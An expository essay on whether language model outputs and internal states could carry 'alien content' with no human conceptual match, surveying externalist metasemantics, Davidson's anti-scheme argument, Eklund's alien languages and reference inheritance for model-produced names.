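# Alien content in language models: whether machine outputs could have meanings that no human concept matches

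## What it would be for a machine's words to have alien content

If someone asks a large language model where the Eiffel Tower stands, it will almost certainly answer "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" or something close to it, and the person will take this as a claim about a tower and a city. Some philosophers of language think this reading assumes too much, because English spelling and grammar do not settle what the sentence means when a machine produces it. It might mean something slightly different from what an English speaker would mean by it, or something that no human sentence means. Meaning of the second kind is called alien content, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers have begun to ask whether language models could have it.

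The Eiffel Tower sentence raises three separate questions. Does it mean anything when a model produces it? If it does, does it mean what the English sentence means, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris? And does the model's internal state that led to the sentence have a content that humans share?

A sceptic will say that a model's sentence means nothing, and that people are speaking loosely when they say a calculator "says" 783. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, concede that they have not refuted this sceptic. Matti Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, sets the doubt aside and assumes that AI systems really use language, because what their sentences would mean is a separate question. Both questions are also separate from what happens inside the machine. A model's sentence could have its plain English meaning while the computation behind it relied on distinctions for which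 people have no word. Or the model's internal states could track just what people track, and the sentence could still mean nothing if meaning requires an intention to communicate and the model has none.

### Content, and what carries it

Content is what a sentence, word or internal state expresses or is about. Cappelen and Dever give the example of the left sock Alan Turing wore when he began his paper on computability, which was not about anything. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", by contrast, is about a tower, a city, and the one being in the other, so it can be true or false.

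Philosophers usually identify a declarative sentence's content with its truth conditions, or how the world has to be for the sentence to be true. David Lewis put this mathematically in a passage Eklund quotes, where he says that the meaning of a sentence could be a function from possible worlds to truth values. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. The function for the Eiffel Tower sentence gives "true" at every world where the tower is in Paris, including those where someone has painted it green, and "false" at a world where the builders put it up in Lyon.

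The vehicle is the physical or formal thing that carries the content, such as a string of letters, a sound, or a pattern of numbers inside a computer. "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" are two vehicles with the same content, while the word "bank" is one vehicle with at least two contents. A language model and its readers plainly share the vehicle, but whether they share the content is less clear. Cappelen and Dever (2024) base their case on this distinction in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, produced strings with the grammar of English. They argue that this grammar doesn't guarantee that the strings had English contents, or that their contents divided into parts where the sentences did.

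For single words, we also need to distinguish extension from intension. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, explains the distinction with the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, both phrases apply to exactly the same animals, so they have the same extension. They still differ in meaning, and this second kind of meaning is the intension, which Putnam glosses as the concept that goes with the term. A more formal definition, now common, makes the intension a rule that determines what the term would apply to in any possible situation. An imaginary animal with a heart and no kidneys would then fall under the first phrase but not the second. Comparing a machine's use of a word with human use over actual cases compares only extensions, so it can miss a difference in intension.

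Semantics describes what the expressions of a language mean, for instance that "Aristotle" stands for Aristotle, and metasemantics describes the facts that give them those meanings. Cappelen and Dever take the term "metasemantics" from Robert Stalnaker and stress that listeners rarely need metasemantics itself. People understand "Aristotle was fond of dogs" without researching the history of the name. Metasemantics becomes useful when ordinary understanding fails, as it may with a machine's sentence.

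### Whether meaning depends on facts outside the speaker

Internalists in metasemantics hold that only facts internal to a speaker determine what the speaker's words mean. Externalists hold that the speaker's surroundings, the history of a word or other people's usage also play a part. Three arguments made externalism a leading view, and most work on machine meaning starts from them.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a long chemical formula, XYZ for short. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that even then, an English speaker's word "water" applied to H2O and his exact duplicate's on Twin Earth applied to XYZ, although the two men had the same feelings and the same inner monologue. A speaker who points at a glass and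 calls the stuff water means whatever is the same liquid as most of what the people around him call water, and it can take any amount of science to find out what counts as the same liquid. Putnam also wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, yet when he said "elm", the word applied to elms.

On Saul Kripke's account of names, as Cappelen and Dever present it, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a causal chain of uses connects him to the present use. The descriptions in a speaker's mind do not determine whom the name refers to, so someone who has most of the facts about Aristotle wrong can still talk about him.

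In *Individualism and the Mental*, Tyler Burge considers how a community of speakers affects what a person's words mean. A patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and his doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. As *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* retells it in a review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind*, the patient drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong. He was deferring to people who know more, so his word meant what theirs does. Burge then imagines the same patient, with nothing inside him changed, in a community that never singled out arthritis as a family of diseases. There the patient has no beliefs about arthritis. In Michael McKinsey's summary, his word concerns a general class of rheumatoid ailments, and only the social and linguistic environment accounts for the difference. McKinsey questions whether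 the case shows as much as philosophers commonly claim.

Externalists also disagree about how to state their view. Putnam's slogan was that meanings "just ain't in the head". The reviewer of Burge's essays thinks this is misleading because the twins on the two planets have different thoughts, so something in their heads does differ. On this view, external reality helps determine which thoughts they have.

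For machines, the choice between externalism and internalism determines where to look for what gives an output its meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever describe a short conventional program that tries to divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds no divisor, and prints "5009 is a prime number". The program's inner workings explain what this output means, because a prime is a number with no such divisor. Nobody can give a comparable explanation based on the millions of connections in a neural network. According to Cappelen and Dever, people who notice this tend to conclude that the system has no content, credit it with wildly alien content, or hope that better tools will find human content somewhere in the computation. They think people who react in any of these ways are looking in the wrong place. A banknote's threads and molecules don't explain why it is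 valuable, since its value depends on what people do with it. Cappelen and Dever allow that a system's internal state may determine part of a content, but not all of it.

If externalists are right, a model's strange internal workings do not prove that its words have alien content. Human brains are also neural networks whose details nobody can follow, yet people can talk about Paris. Externalism also implies that familiar workings would not prove familiar content, since the duplicates in Putnam's story are internally identical but mean different things by "water".

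### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The program turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through many layers. Each layer uses its weights, which are adjustable numbers, to combine and transform the vectors into new ones, called activations. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, write the internal state at one point of this process as z = (z₁, …, zₘ), where each zᵢ is one activation. After the last layer, the program assigns a probability to every token on the list, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights begin as random numbers. Developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by humans. A procedure repeatedly shifts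 the weights slightly to lower a score that measures the prediction error. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results.

Given this history, Pierucci and colleagues expect the model's internal states to overlap a good deal with human concepts, because human categories are prominent regularities in human text. But they also expect training to build intermediate structures that help with prediction, and these need not all match a concept people have. Only measurement can show whether any of them are unmatched and, if so, how large that part is.

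### Alien content and alien metasemantics

Cappelen and Dever define alien contents as contents that are not human contents. In their main example, lifespans in some community are falling, and researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. The system singles out a crucial factor and identifies some instances of it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds, a recent high-pressure system. The factor could turn out to be a known disease, or it could be something that no human predicate, simple or complex, matches.

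The definition could cover content that people do not express or only content that they cannot express. Cappelen and Dever need only the former, and they discuss how people might acquire alien content. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reports a real case in which four top grandmasters learned new chess concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. Those concepts were alien only in the sense that no human had them yet. Pierucci and colleagues are concerned with something stronger, a distinction inside a model for which no human concept is adequate. Eklund uses "alien" more narrowly, for languages whose sentences differ in structure from human ones.

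People also call AI systems alien for reasons unrelated to content. Pierucci and colleagues mention unusual capabilities, goals that diverge from human goals, and scientific ideas that researchers were unlikely to reach by themselves. People can describe all of these in words they already have, as when they say that a machine plans to deceive its developers.

Alien metasemantics is a way of fixing meaning that differs in kind from how human words get their meanings. Cappelen and Dever note that alien metasemantics and alien content can each occur without the other. Neither is present when a person says that Aristotle was fond of dogs, because the content is familiar and so is the chain of uses that connects the name to Aristotle.

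Cappelen and Dever use GPT-3 and the sentence "snow is white" to illustrate familiar content with an alien metasemantics. Much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and they raise the possibility that the archive's procedures for extracting and storing text help determine what the model means. No human word gets its meaning that way, but the sentence could still mean that snow is white.

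The data-mining system can illustrate the reverse. Suppose its label for the crucial factor gets its meaning from causal contact with instances of the factor, much as "water" does from contact with water. Philosophers know this mechanism well, but the label has alien content if no human predicate matches the factor.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that serves as a guide to the world economy and combines both kinds of strangeness. The contents of its outputs are probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. The simulated games it plays and the way stock indices typically react to its outputs together determine these contents.

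An argument that machines get their meanings in an unusual way is therefore no argument that they mean unusual things.

### How the question arose

In 2021, Cappelen and Dever listed wildly alien content among the conclusions that people wrongly draw from the obscurity of neural networks. They aimed to adapt externalist theories so that an AI system's output "high risk" could mean high risk. In a paper they posted in 2024, they explored the alternative and concluded that AI systems could have both alien contents and an alien metasemantics, though they called much of the discussion exploratory.

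Eklund wrote his essay partly in response. He thinks there could be languages with a structure unlike that of human languages. He also considers whether a model's familiar-looking sentences might already belong to such a language, because the model processes them so differently from how people do. He calls this a speculation and says it "faces all sorts of problems", the plainest being that a general learning system may well be able to learn English with its actual structure.

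Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of models, have also taken up the question. In 2025 Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind took it as a premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, including even ordinary notions such as sentiment or topic, and proposed new words to bridge the difference. They point to the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues conjecture that it reflected a general concept that people have yet to understand. In 2026 Pierucci and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis that a model may contain distinctions no human concept captures, and left it to experiments to establish whether any trained model does.

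## Kinds of alien content, and whether they are possible

The cause of falling lifespans that the data-mining system isolates might be a disease that no doctor has detected. It might also be a factor that cuts across "disease", "violence" and every other category people use, so that they would hardly know what to look for. Both would be alien content as Cappelen and Dever define it, but only the unclassifiable factor seems very strange. Eklund sorts their examples into odd predicates, words of unfamiliar logical categories, and sentence-like items without truth conditions. He finds it rather obvious that a language could have odd predicates. He believes the other two kinds are possible too, but thinks there are complications.

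### Predicates like "grue"

A predicate such as "is green" sorts things into those it applies to and the rest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" for a puzzle about induction. As Eklund defines it, something is grue exactly if it is green and observed before a certain future time t, or blue and not observed before t. If t is the first moment of 2050, four gemstones sort as follows.

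| Stone | Colour | Observed before 2050? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald in a museum today | green | yes | yes |
| Emerald that miners first uncover in 2060 | green | no | no |
| Sapphire in a museum today | blue | yes | no |
| Sapphire that miners first uncover in 2060 | blue | no | yes |

A thing is "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or is not examined before 2050 and is blue. The predicate applies both to a green emerald in a museum today and to a blue sapphire that stays underground until 2050, and neither stone has to change colour. Goodman's puzzle was that every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2060.

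Whether a definition needs an "or" depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t", just as we define "grue" using "green" and "blue". So an "or" in the definition doesn't prove that a property is odd. Eklund therefore calls a predicate grue-like if the property itself seems disjunctive, whatever words people use to pick it out.

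The lifespan factor, with its hospital patients, migratory birds and high-pressure system, looks grue-like in this sense. Cappelen and Dever point out that people would at least know its logical category, because the system uses its label to sort things. People might learn it from examples. If no number of examples taught them how to apply it to new cases, they could still look for a human category that comes close. Eklund speculates that some human language already has simple words that would strike outsiders as grue-like. He does not call such a language alien, because "The emerald is grue" still applies a predicate to a thing.

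The comparison with "grue" is limited because English speakers can define "grue" in one line, whereas Cappelen and Dever stipulate that no human predicate, however complex, matches the factor in their harder case. "Grue" shows that there are predicates people would never have chosen, but not whether there are any they could not define.

### Unfamiliar categories, and sentences without truth conditions

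A language can look very different from English and still have meanings of the same kind. Eklund, in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, mentions creatures that communicate by electric impulses or odours, and he considers such differences of format fairly trivial. He also cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a language has no nouns, so "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". That language is odd, but it still uses verbs, which are a familiar category. A more radically alien language would have expressions that are neither names nor predicates nor anything else that logicians recognise, either in place of the familiar categories or in addition to them.

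Cappelen and Dever illustrate this case with a system that makes maps. Even ordinary maps lack much of the structure of sentences, such as subject and predicate, "every", "and" and "not". They then suppose that the system can redesign its methods to represent its surroundings better. It adopts a non-Euclidean geometry and projections less and less natural to people. It merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and each symbol's contribution comes to depend on all the other symbols. At some point, they think, it would be unsurprising if people could neither understand nor translate the maps.

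Maps are a doubtful place to start, however. In a review of Eklund's *Alien Structure* (2024), Mahant (2025) reports Eklund's view that maps differ from sentences in syntax but may still express the same kind of propositions. A map that puts the dot for Paris below and to the left of the dot for Brussels has much the same content as the sentence "Paris is south-west of Brussels". The redesigned maps are harder to read, but a strange projection mainly changes the vehicle that carries the content. Cappelen and Dever would need a further reason to think that the content had changed category as well.

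Their remark about GPT-3 goes further. They write that if the model's outputs mean anything, the contents might have no truth conditions at all. They mention constraints on probability functions. One such constraint would require a hearer to think rain at least twice as likely as snow. A person's opinions can meet or fail this requirement, but the requirement itself is neither true nor false. They also mention rules for updating a "scoreboard", a running record of what a conversation has established. A sentence's content would then be an instruction for changing the record. They offer no evidence that GPT-3's sentences work in either way, and observe only that English syntax does not rule it out.

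Eklund replies that a lack of truth conditions need not be very strange. Expressivists hold that some human sentences lack them. On their account, someone who calls murder wrong is voicing an attitude, not describing anything. He thinks a sentence would be more alien if it described the world much as "Snow is white" does and still had no truth conditions. Even philosophers who explain meaning by something other than truth conditions, such as the inferences a sentence permits, accept that declarative sentences have them.

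David Lewis wrote that semantics without truth conditions is not semantics. He was criticising the idea that a theory of meaning could consist of rules for translating one language into another, which a person could follow without understanding either. Eklund agrees that a theory of meaning must connect with what speakers understand, but he sees no argument that only truth can make the connection. Some verificationists, for example, could grant that truth and provability are different and still explain what a sentence means by what would prove it. If there is one alternative to truth, Eklund expects many more, and he writes "truth*" for whichever of them an alien language might use.

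### Unnamed, unlearnable and inexpressible content

People may be unable to express a content only because nobody has come across it. If doctors learned of an undetected disease, they would name it. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are another example. A grue-like predicate would be a harder case if it were so irregular that people could never learn it in practice, even though it belongs to a familiar category and some long definition might capture it. No definition, however long, and no amount of teaching could convey a content that is inexpressible in principle.

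Evidence for one kind of alien content is not evidence for the next. Cappelen and Dever mention Thomas Kuhn's idea that successive scientific theories may lack a common language, so that physicists before Einstein perhaps could not fully express the relativistic notion of mass. But physicists did learn it, so a language can be unable to express a content at a given time even though its speakers can learn that content.

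These degrees do not correspond to Eklund's classification either. He allows that people might in principle learn and use a language that is alien in his structural sense. But a grue-like predicate, which he does not count as alien, might be one that no one could ever understand.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Davidson gave the best-known argument against the possibility of content that is inexpressible in principle in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973). He was attacking conceptual relativism, the view that different peoples or periods organise experience through different systems of concepts, and that what is true depends on the system.

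1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another. Two groups have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails.
2. Suppose it fails completely. Something must still make the foreign activity a language. One could reply at once that any evidence against translatability is also evidence that the activity is not speech. Davidson finds this too quick, because it merely makes translatability part of the definition of a language.
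3. A defender of alien schemes therefore needs an account of what a scheme is that does not mention translation. The usual accounts are that a scheme organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
4. Organising requires several things to organise. A person can arrange the shirts and shoes in a closet, but an order to arrange the closet itself, and nothing in it, would be baffling. Anyone who can tell which things a foreign scheme organises already has concepts for those things, so some translation is possible.
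5. A theory that fits all the possible evidence is simply a true theory. A scheme different from one's own would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
6. Nobody understands what truth is for a language except by way of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield, for each sentence, a statement such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the last three words translate the French. "True but untranslatable" therefore makes no sense.
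7. Now suppose that translation fails only in part. An interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and can begin only by assuming that they are mostly right. If a companion points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use "yawl" differently. No sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in belief.

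According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, it follows that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people had concepts radically different from their own. For machines, this would mean that if a system's outputs are language at all, people can translate them with enough work.

The first of Cappelen and Dever's two replies is that people might apply Davidson's method and get no translation. They could recognise an activity as intelligent and see that it sorts objects into categories, yet find that none of their own categories sorts the objects the same way. Such a case would weaken the claim that evidence of a language is always evidence of a translatable one. A follower of Davidson would answer that the system may be using a familiar category and making mistakes. That answer becomes less convincing the longer the system sorts new objects consistently and people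 benefit from relying on it.

Cappelen and Dever's second reply, which they consider more important, is that the method may not apply to present AI systems. An interpreter in Davidson's tradition starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge. Present AI systems, they think, have nothing like desires, and have states that resemble beliefs only by analogy. A failure to translate these systems would then not be evidence about whether their outputs have content. But someone who doubts that machines mean anything can cite the same lack of beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an interpreter might be able to use people's desires instead, since people build these systems to serve those desires.

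In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Manuel Hernández Iglesias objects from within Davidson's own programme that if no two languages can be mutually untranslatable, it becomes hard to explain how people learn languages and how languages evolve. A toddler's language, for instance, has no translation for "inflation", yet the toddler grows up to use the word. He wants to correct the case against conceptual relativism, not to rescue relativism.

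Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's conclusion itself. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he took it to restrict what exists to what people could conceive, which he regarded as a form of idealism. He asked readers to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a philosopher among them argued that nothing lay beyond their concepts, he would be wrong, and other beings might likewise understand things that ordinary adults never could. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* describes his position as radical realism, the view that there may later be conceptions of the world that people could not understand now. Nagel's case supports the possibility of facts beyond human concepts, but alien content also requires something that represents those facts.

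*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* also defends Davidson, but concedes part of Nagel's position. A child may speak a language in which adults can state truths that the child cannot conceive. Similarly, every truth might be statable in human words, including some that no human can grasp. Davidson could then keep his claim about translation and still allow that the world has features people cannot conceive. If so, a machine's output could have an exact English translation that nobody understands.

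### Eklund's tests for a supposed alien language

Eklund defends the possibility of alien languages mainly by asking "why not?" and rejecting the particular arguments that they are impossible. In his book he adds, as Mahant quotes him, that it would be a miracle if all possible languages were among the familiar ones. Davidson wrote in a late work that anyone who does not understand predication does not understand how any sentence works. Eklund suspects that Davidson had considered only sentences of familiar languages.

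Examples are harder to find than this confidence suggests. Agustín Rayo describes a language in which all symbols belong to one category and every string of them corresponds to a set of possible worlds. Eklund compares its structure to that of coordinates. On a street map, "D7" picks out a square, although neither "D" nor "7" names or describes it. Likewise, the symbols in one of Rayo's strings together determine a set of worlds, but none of them refers to anything or attributes a property.

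Eklund thinks such an example has to pass two tests. First, it has to be a system of representation. Being matched with truth conditions may not be enough for that, because anyone could pair the number plates of parked cars with sets of possible worlds, and the plates still would not mean anything. Second, the system has to be alien below the surface. Frank Ramsey observed that nothing rules out propositions made up entirely of expressions of one type. Peter Sullivan, discussing this, writes that such expressions would belong to thought of a very different logical shape, and that people can make no sense of a string like "Socrates Plato".

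Eklund replies that they easily can. Suppose that putting two names side by side expresses that their bearers are identical. "Socrates Plato" then expresses that Socrates is identical to Plato, which is false but ordinary. Under a similar convention, "mortal senile wise" could express that something is mortal, senile and wise. An English speaker could quickly learn both conventions. Rayo's language may also express only ordinary content, since its sentences have ordinary truth conditions.

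Eklund lists several possible accounts of what makes a system a representation. On the first, which he calls superficialist, anything that matches up suitably with sets of possible worlds is a representation, and unusual surface features can make it alien. Rayo's language easily qualifies, but "Socrates Plato" seems to qualify too, which would make alien languages easy to construct.

A metaphysics-first answer begins with what propositions are. Suppose every simple proposition is Russellian, meaning that it is a complex of one or more objects and a property or relation. Then a system represents only if its sentences can express such complexes, and no language can express an alien kind of proposition, because there are none. Someone with a more liberal theory of propositions could agree with the superficialist. On this approach, whether alien languages are possible would depend on the correct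 theory of propositions, which philosophers still dispute.

The cognition-first answer is that a system is a representation if some possible thinker could use it as one. If every such thinker has to turn "Socrates Plato" into a thought that contains a relation, like "Socrates is identical to Plato", the language is only superficially alien. It is really alien if the thought can consist of two names with nothing to relate them.

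Eklund illustrates how someone might argue for this answer by imagining a language with a separate, unstructured sentence for every set of possible worlds. People could not speak it, because it has infinitely many sentences with no parts to learn them by, but perhaps a higher being could. A cognition-first philosopher may deny even that, arguing that nothing would explain how one of these sentences came to stand for one set of worlds and not another. An opponent can respond by stipulating that "S" is an unstructured sentence that expresses what "snow is white" expresses. The cognition-first philosopher then has to insist that "S" only looks unstructured. Eklund presents all this as speculation and is unsure how attracted he is to the view.

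The choice between these answers matters a good deal for language models. The superficialist finds nothing alien in a sentence with an English surface. The cognition-first philosopher has to ask how the model processes the sentence, and Eklund's speculation about models with general learning mechanisms bears on that question. Mahant raises the related problem that if sentences with an odd syntax can express familiar propositions, sentences with a familiar syntax might express alien ones. We need a theory of how sentences connect with contents to tell which kind of proposition a sentence expresses, and he suggests that this theory may have to include the speakers' conventions and cognitive capacities.

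### Defining alienness by what people can understand

*How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026), the published reply to Eklund, gives speakers' capacities a central role and denies that any language is alien in Eklund's structural sense. Eklund's book distinguishes describing a structure from presenting it. People already describe alien structure when they say that angels might have terms for something other than objects. A sentence presents a structure if it also makes the structure plain. "Socrates is wise" presents an object as having a property, whereas a single letter "A" with the same truth conditions does not. In Eklund's view, human languages can describe alien structure but cannot present it.

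Richardson thinks that human languages could do both, by piggybacking. If the angels have a word "flurg", an English speaker can stipulate that F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had anticipated this and answered that F would still not represent the thing in the way the angels do. Richardson therefore strengthens the stipulation. To return to the letter "A", if the inverted V stands for being wise, the crossbar for Socrates, and their being joined for Socrates having the property, then the letter displays the same structure as the sentence. Mathematicians call a correspondence like this a homomorphism, a function h for which h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b). Combining the parts and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping the parts first and then combining them.

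This works for "Socrates is wise" because English speakers know which parts to match. Richardson admits that he cannot construct such a map for an alien expression, since that would presuppose that his own terms can capture its structure. He instead stipulates that F has a logical form that preserves whatever matters in the form of the alien term. He grants that this may be impossible in practice but sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle. This stipulation is the weakest step in his argument, because F takes its structure entirely from the angels' language, and Eklund can reply that such a word is already part of that language.

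A human who used F would in any case lack something the angels have, and Richardson builds his own definition on this. Philosophers disagree about what it is to understand an utterance. On the indirect view, a person understands it by knowing, believing or perceiving that it means such and such. On the direct view, the person has to entertain or believe the content itself. Richardson suspects that both views describe a real kind of understanding. People could understand "flurg" indirectly, since they would know roughly what it is supposed to refer to, but they might never have the thought an angel has on hearing it.

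He then defines an alien language as one that people can directly understand in full only by using cognitive resources that familiar languages do not require, or by using familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. His example is a language that speakers can directly understand only by forming mental images. If familiar languages never require imagery, this one is alien, even though humans can form images and might learn it. An alien language in this sense can be beyond human reach, but it does not have to be.

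"Grue" is not alien by this standard, since anyone who understands "green", "blue" and "before" can understand it directly. The lifespan factor might not be alien either, if it turned out to be a very long combination of ordinary conditions. A person could then follow each part of the definition without being able to hold the whole in mind.

### Counting the distinctions a network could make

The same question arises about a model's internal states, even when no sentences are involved. Pierucci and colleagues answer it with a definition and a counting argument. Let M be the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let H be the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. Pierucci and colleagues call the members of the remainder, X = M \ H, xeno-representations. They count an internal structure as representing a distinction only if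 it varies systematically with some regularity over a range of contexts and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation.

The words "available to them" make the definition weaker than the name suggests. Pierucci and colleagues list imaginary specimens that range from the merely unnamed to the possibly inexpressible. One is the "echoid", which makes distant positions in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. They say that people could describe it completely. Researchers could identify the structures at the other end of the list only by their effects and their relations to other states. Pierucci and colleagues hope that people will come to understand some of the specimens.

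The counting argument is meant to show that there are far more possible distinctions than human descriptions. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a text is in English or mentions a city, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. A distinction puts each pattern either in or out of a category, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, possible distinctions. No language has words for more than a tiny fraction of them.

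The general version treats the model's possible internal states as an infinite set Z and counts every subset of Z as a property that a state can have. A description is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. One can list all such strings, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of any set outnumber its members. Suppose that someone assigns a property to every state, and collect the states that lack the property assigned to them. This collection is itself a property, but it cannot be the one assigned to any state s, because s would then have it exactly if s lacked it. Because Z is infinite, its subsets outnumber the whole numbers and therefore the descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

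The mathematics is sound, but it applies to much more than language models. Sets of whole numbers also outnumber their descriptions, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is full of alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most of the properties they count divide the space of states arbitrarily, and that no model tracks or uses them.

Pierucci and colleagues also grant that a real network stores its numbers with finite precision and so has only some finite number N of states. There are then 2^N properties, and each can be described by marking every state yes or no. For the ten features, this list has 1,024 entries and would fit on a page. Most properties have no description that is much shorter. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ binary strings with under 1,014 digits, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a code that short. With thirty features the list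 has more than a billion entries, and for a large model it would be too long for people to write down. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that in practice there is a gap in complexity between arbitrary distinctions and the compact descriptions that scientists can use.

Every sorting that a network makes has a finite description, however, because the network's weights and program determine every activation for every input. For example, "the inputs for which activation 512 in layer 20 exceeds 0.3, in the network with these weights" describes a sorting exactly, and the full description needs only the list of weights, the program and one more line. The same holds for any distinction that later layers draw among the activations, because the weights fix that too. This network therefore does not make any sorting that needs a much longer description, and a property with no finite description cannot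 be a xeno-representation in any actual network.

Still, such a description does not give anyone a concept. A person could have a complete file of the weights, quote the line about activation 512, and have no idea what the selected inputs have in common. Counting descriptions is therefore the wrong way to measure what people can understand. It makes H look too small because it compares H with sortings that no model uses. It also inflates H by including every string people could write down, even those they don't understand.

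Even a short description of a content may not give us a concept for it. Pierucci and colleagues imagine the vector a model uses for love, z_A, and the one it uses for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, z_B. The point halfway between them is ½z_A + ½z_B. They note that its existence alone is of no interest, since any two vectors have a midpoint. But suppose that researchers pushed the model's internal state towards it and the text changed in a regular way, with passages about relationships becoming increasingly about consistency and its limits. The researchers would then have a formula that exactly locates a distinction the model uses, but they might still have no concept that fits it.

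## Whether model outputs inherit the meanings of English words

A model may use internal distinctions that people can express in a formula but have no concept for. But its sentences are made of words that people were using before the model existed. If those words keep their meanings, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" means the same thing when a model writes it as when a tour guide says it, regardless of how the model works internally. This is the best argument that model outputs have familiar content.

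### The path of one name

Suppose a student called Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a single line, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts the news to a friend. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether the name would also refer to Peano if a language model trained on the same line produced a similar sentence.

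*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) divides Kripke's account of names into the fixing of a reference and its transmission. Someone fixes the reference by naming a person who is present, as Peano's parents did, or by stipulating that the name belongs to whoever fits a certain description. Other people hear the name from someone who already uses it and intend to use it as that person does. This intention preserves the reference as the name passes from Peano's parents to his colleagues, then to historians, and eventually to whoever wrote the line Luke read. That writer was wrong about what Peano did but still meant the same man.

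After that, the links are computational steps rather than people. A program copies the line into a file of training text, which preserves the spelling. Defenders of inheritance hold that copying also preserves the history, since the letters are in the file only because someone used Peano's name. The program then cuts the text into tokens, perhaps splitting "Peano" in two, and training adjusts the weights until the model predicts such tokens better. The weights may contain no copy of the line, but the model tends to produce the name in certain contexts because people used it for Peano in similar ones. Koch argues that this kind of training can sustain reference, and most of the dispute is about whether he is right.

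### What could carry the meaning across

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's message, which is about Peano, with an identical pattern that ants happen to leave in the sand, which is about nobody. They explain the difference by Luke's membership in a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge cannot explain it, because his only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better. If they are right, whether a model's words refer to things depends on whether the model belongs to such a community too, not on whether it has tasted an apple or seen an elm.

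They do not claim to have settled this, though they take it as initial evidence that models converse much as members do. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words referred to things outside. But Izzy is human and has wants and beliefs, so the case will not persuade anyone who thinks that models lack them.

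The argument applies to words whose reference depends on history or on experts, such as "Peano", "water" and "elm". Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything when it uses these words. They also allow that a model's words may have a less determinate reference than a person's if the model is trained on text from many communities. "Football", for instance, names different games in different countries.

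Koch defends the stronger claim that many expressions in model outputs refer, and to the same things as when people use them. He begins with proper names and extends the argument to what he calls paradigm terms, a much larger class that includes words for natural and social kinds. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this strategy needlessly controversial and offers an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do with words. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the causal account against Green.

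Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar conclusion by applying two existing theories of language. One is Gareth Evans's account of naming practices. A naming practice is a body of information that a community associates with a name, some of which may be false. Producers of the practice deal with the named thing directly, can recognise it, and keep the information up to date. Consumers only store the information and use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but still refers to Aristotle with it. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They store the relevant information, since they can answer questions about the bearer of a name and rephrase their answers. On this account, models use names meaningfully, although they depend on people to maintain the connection between names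 and things.

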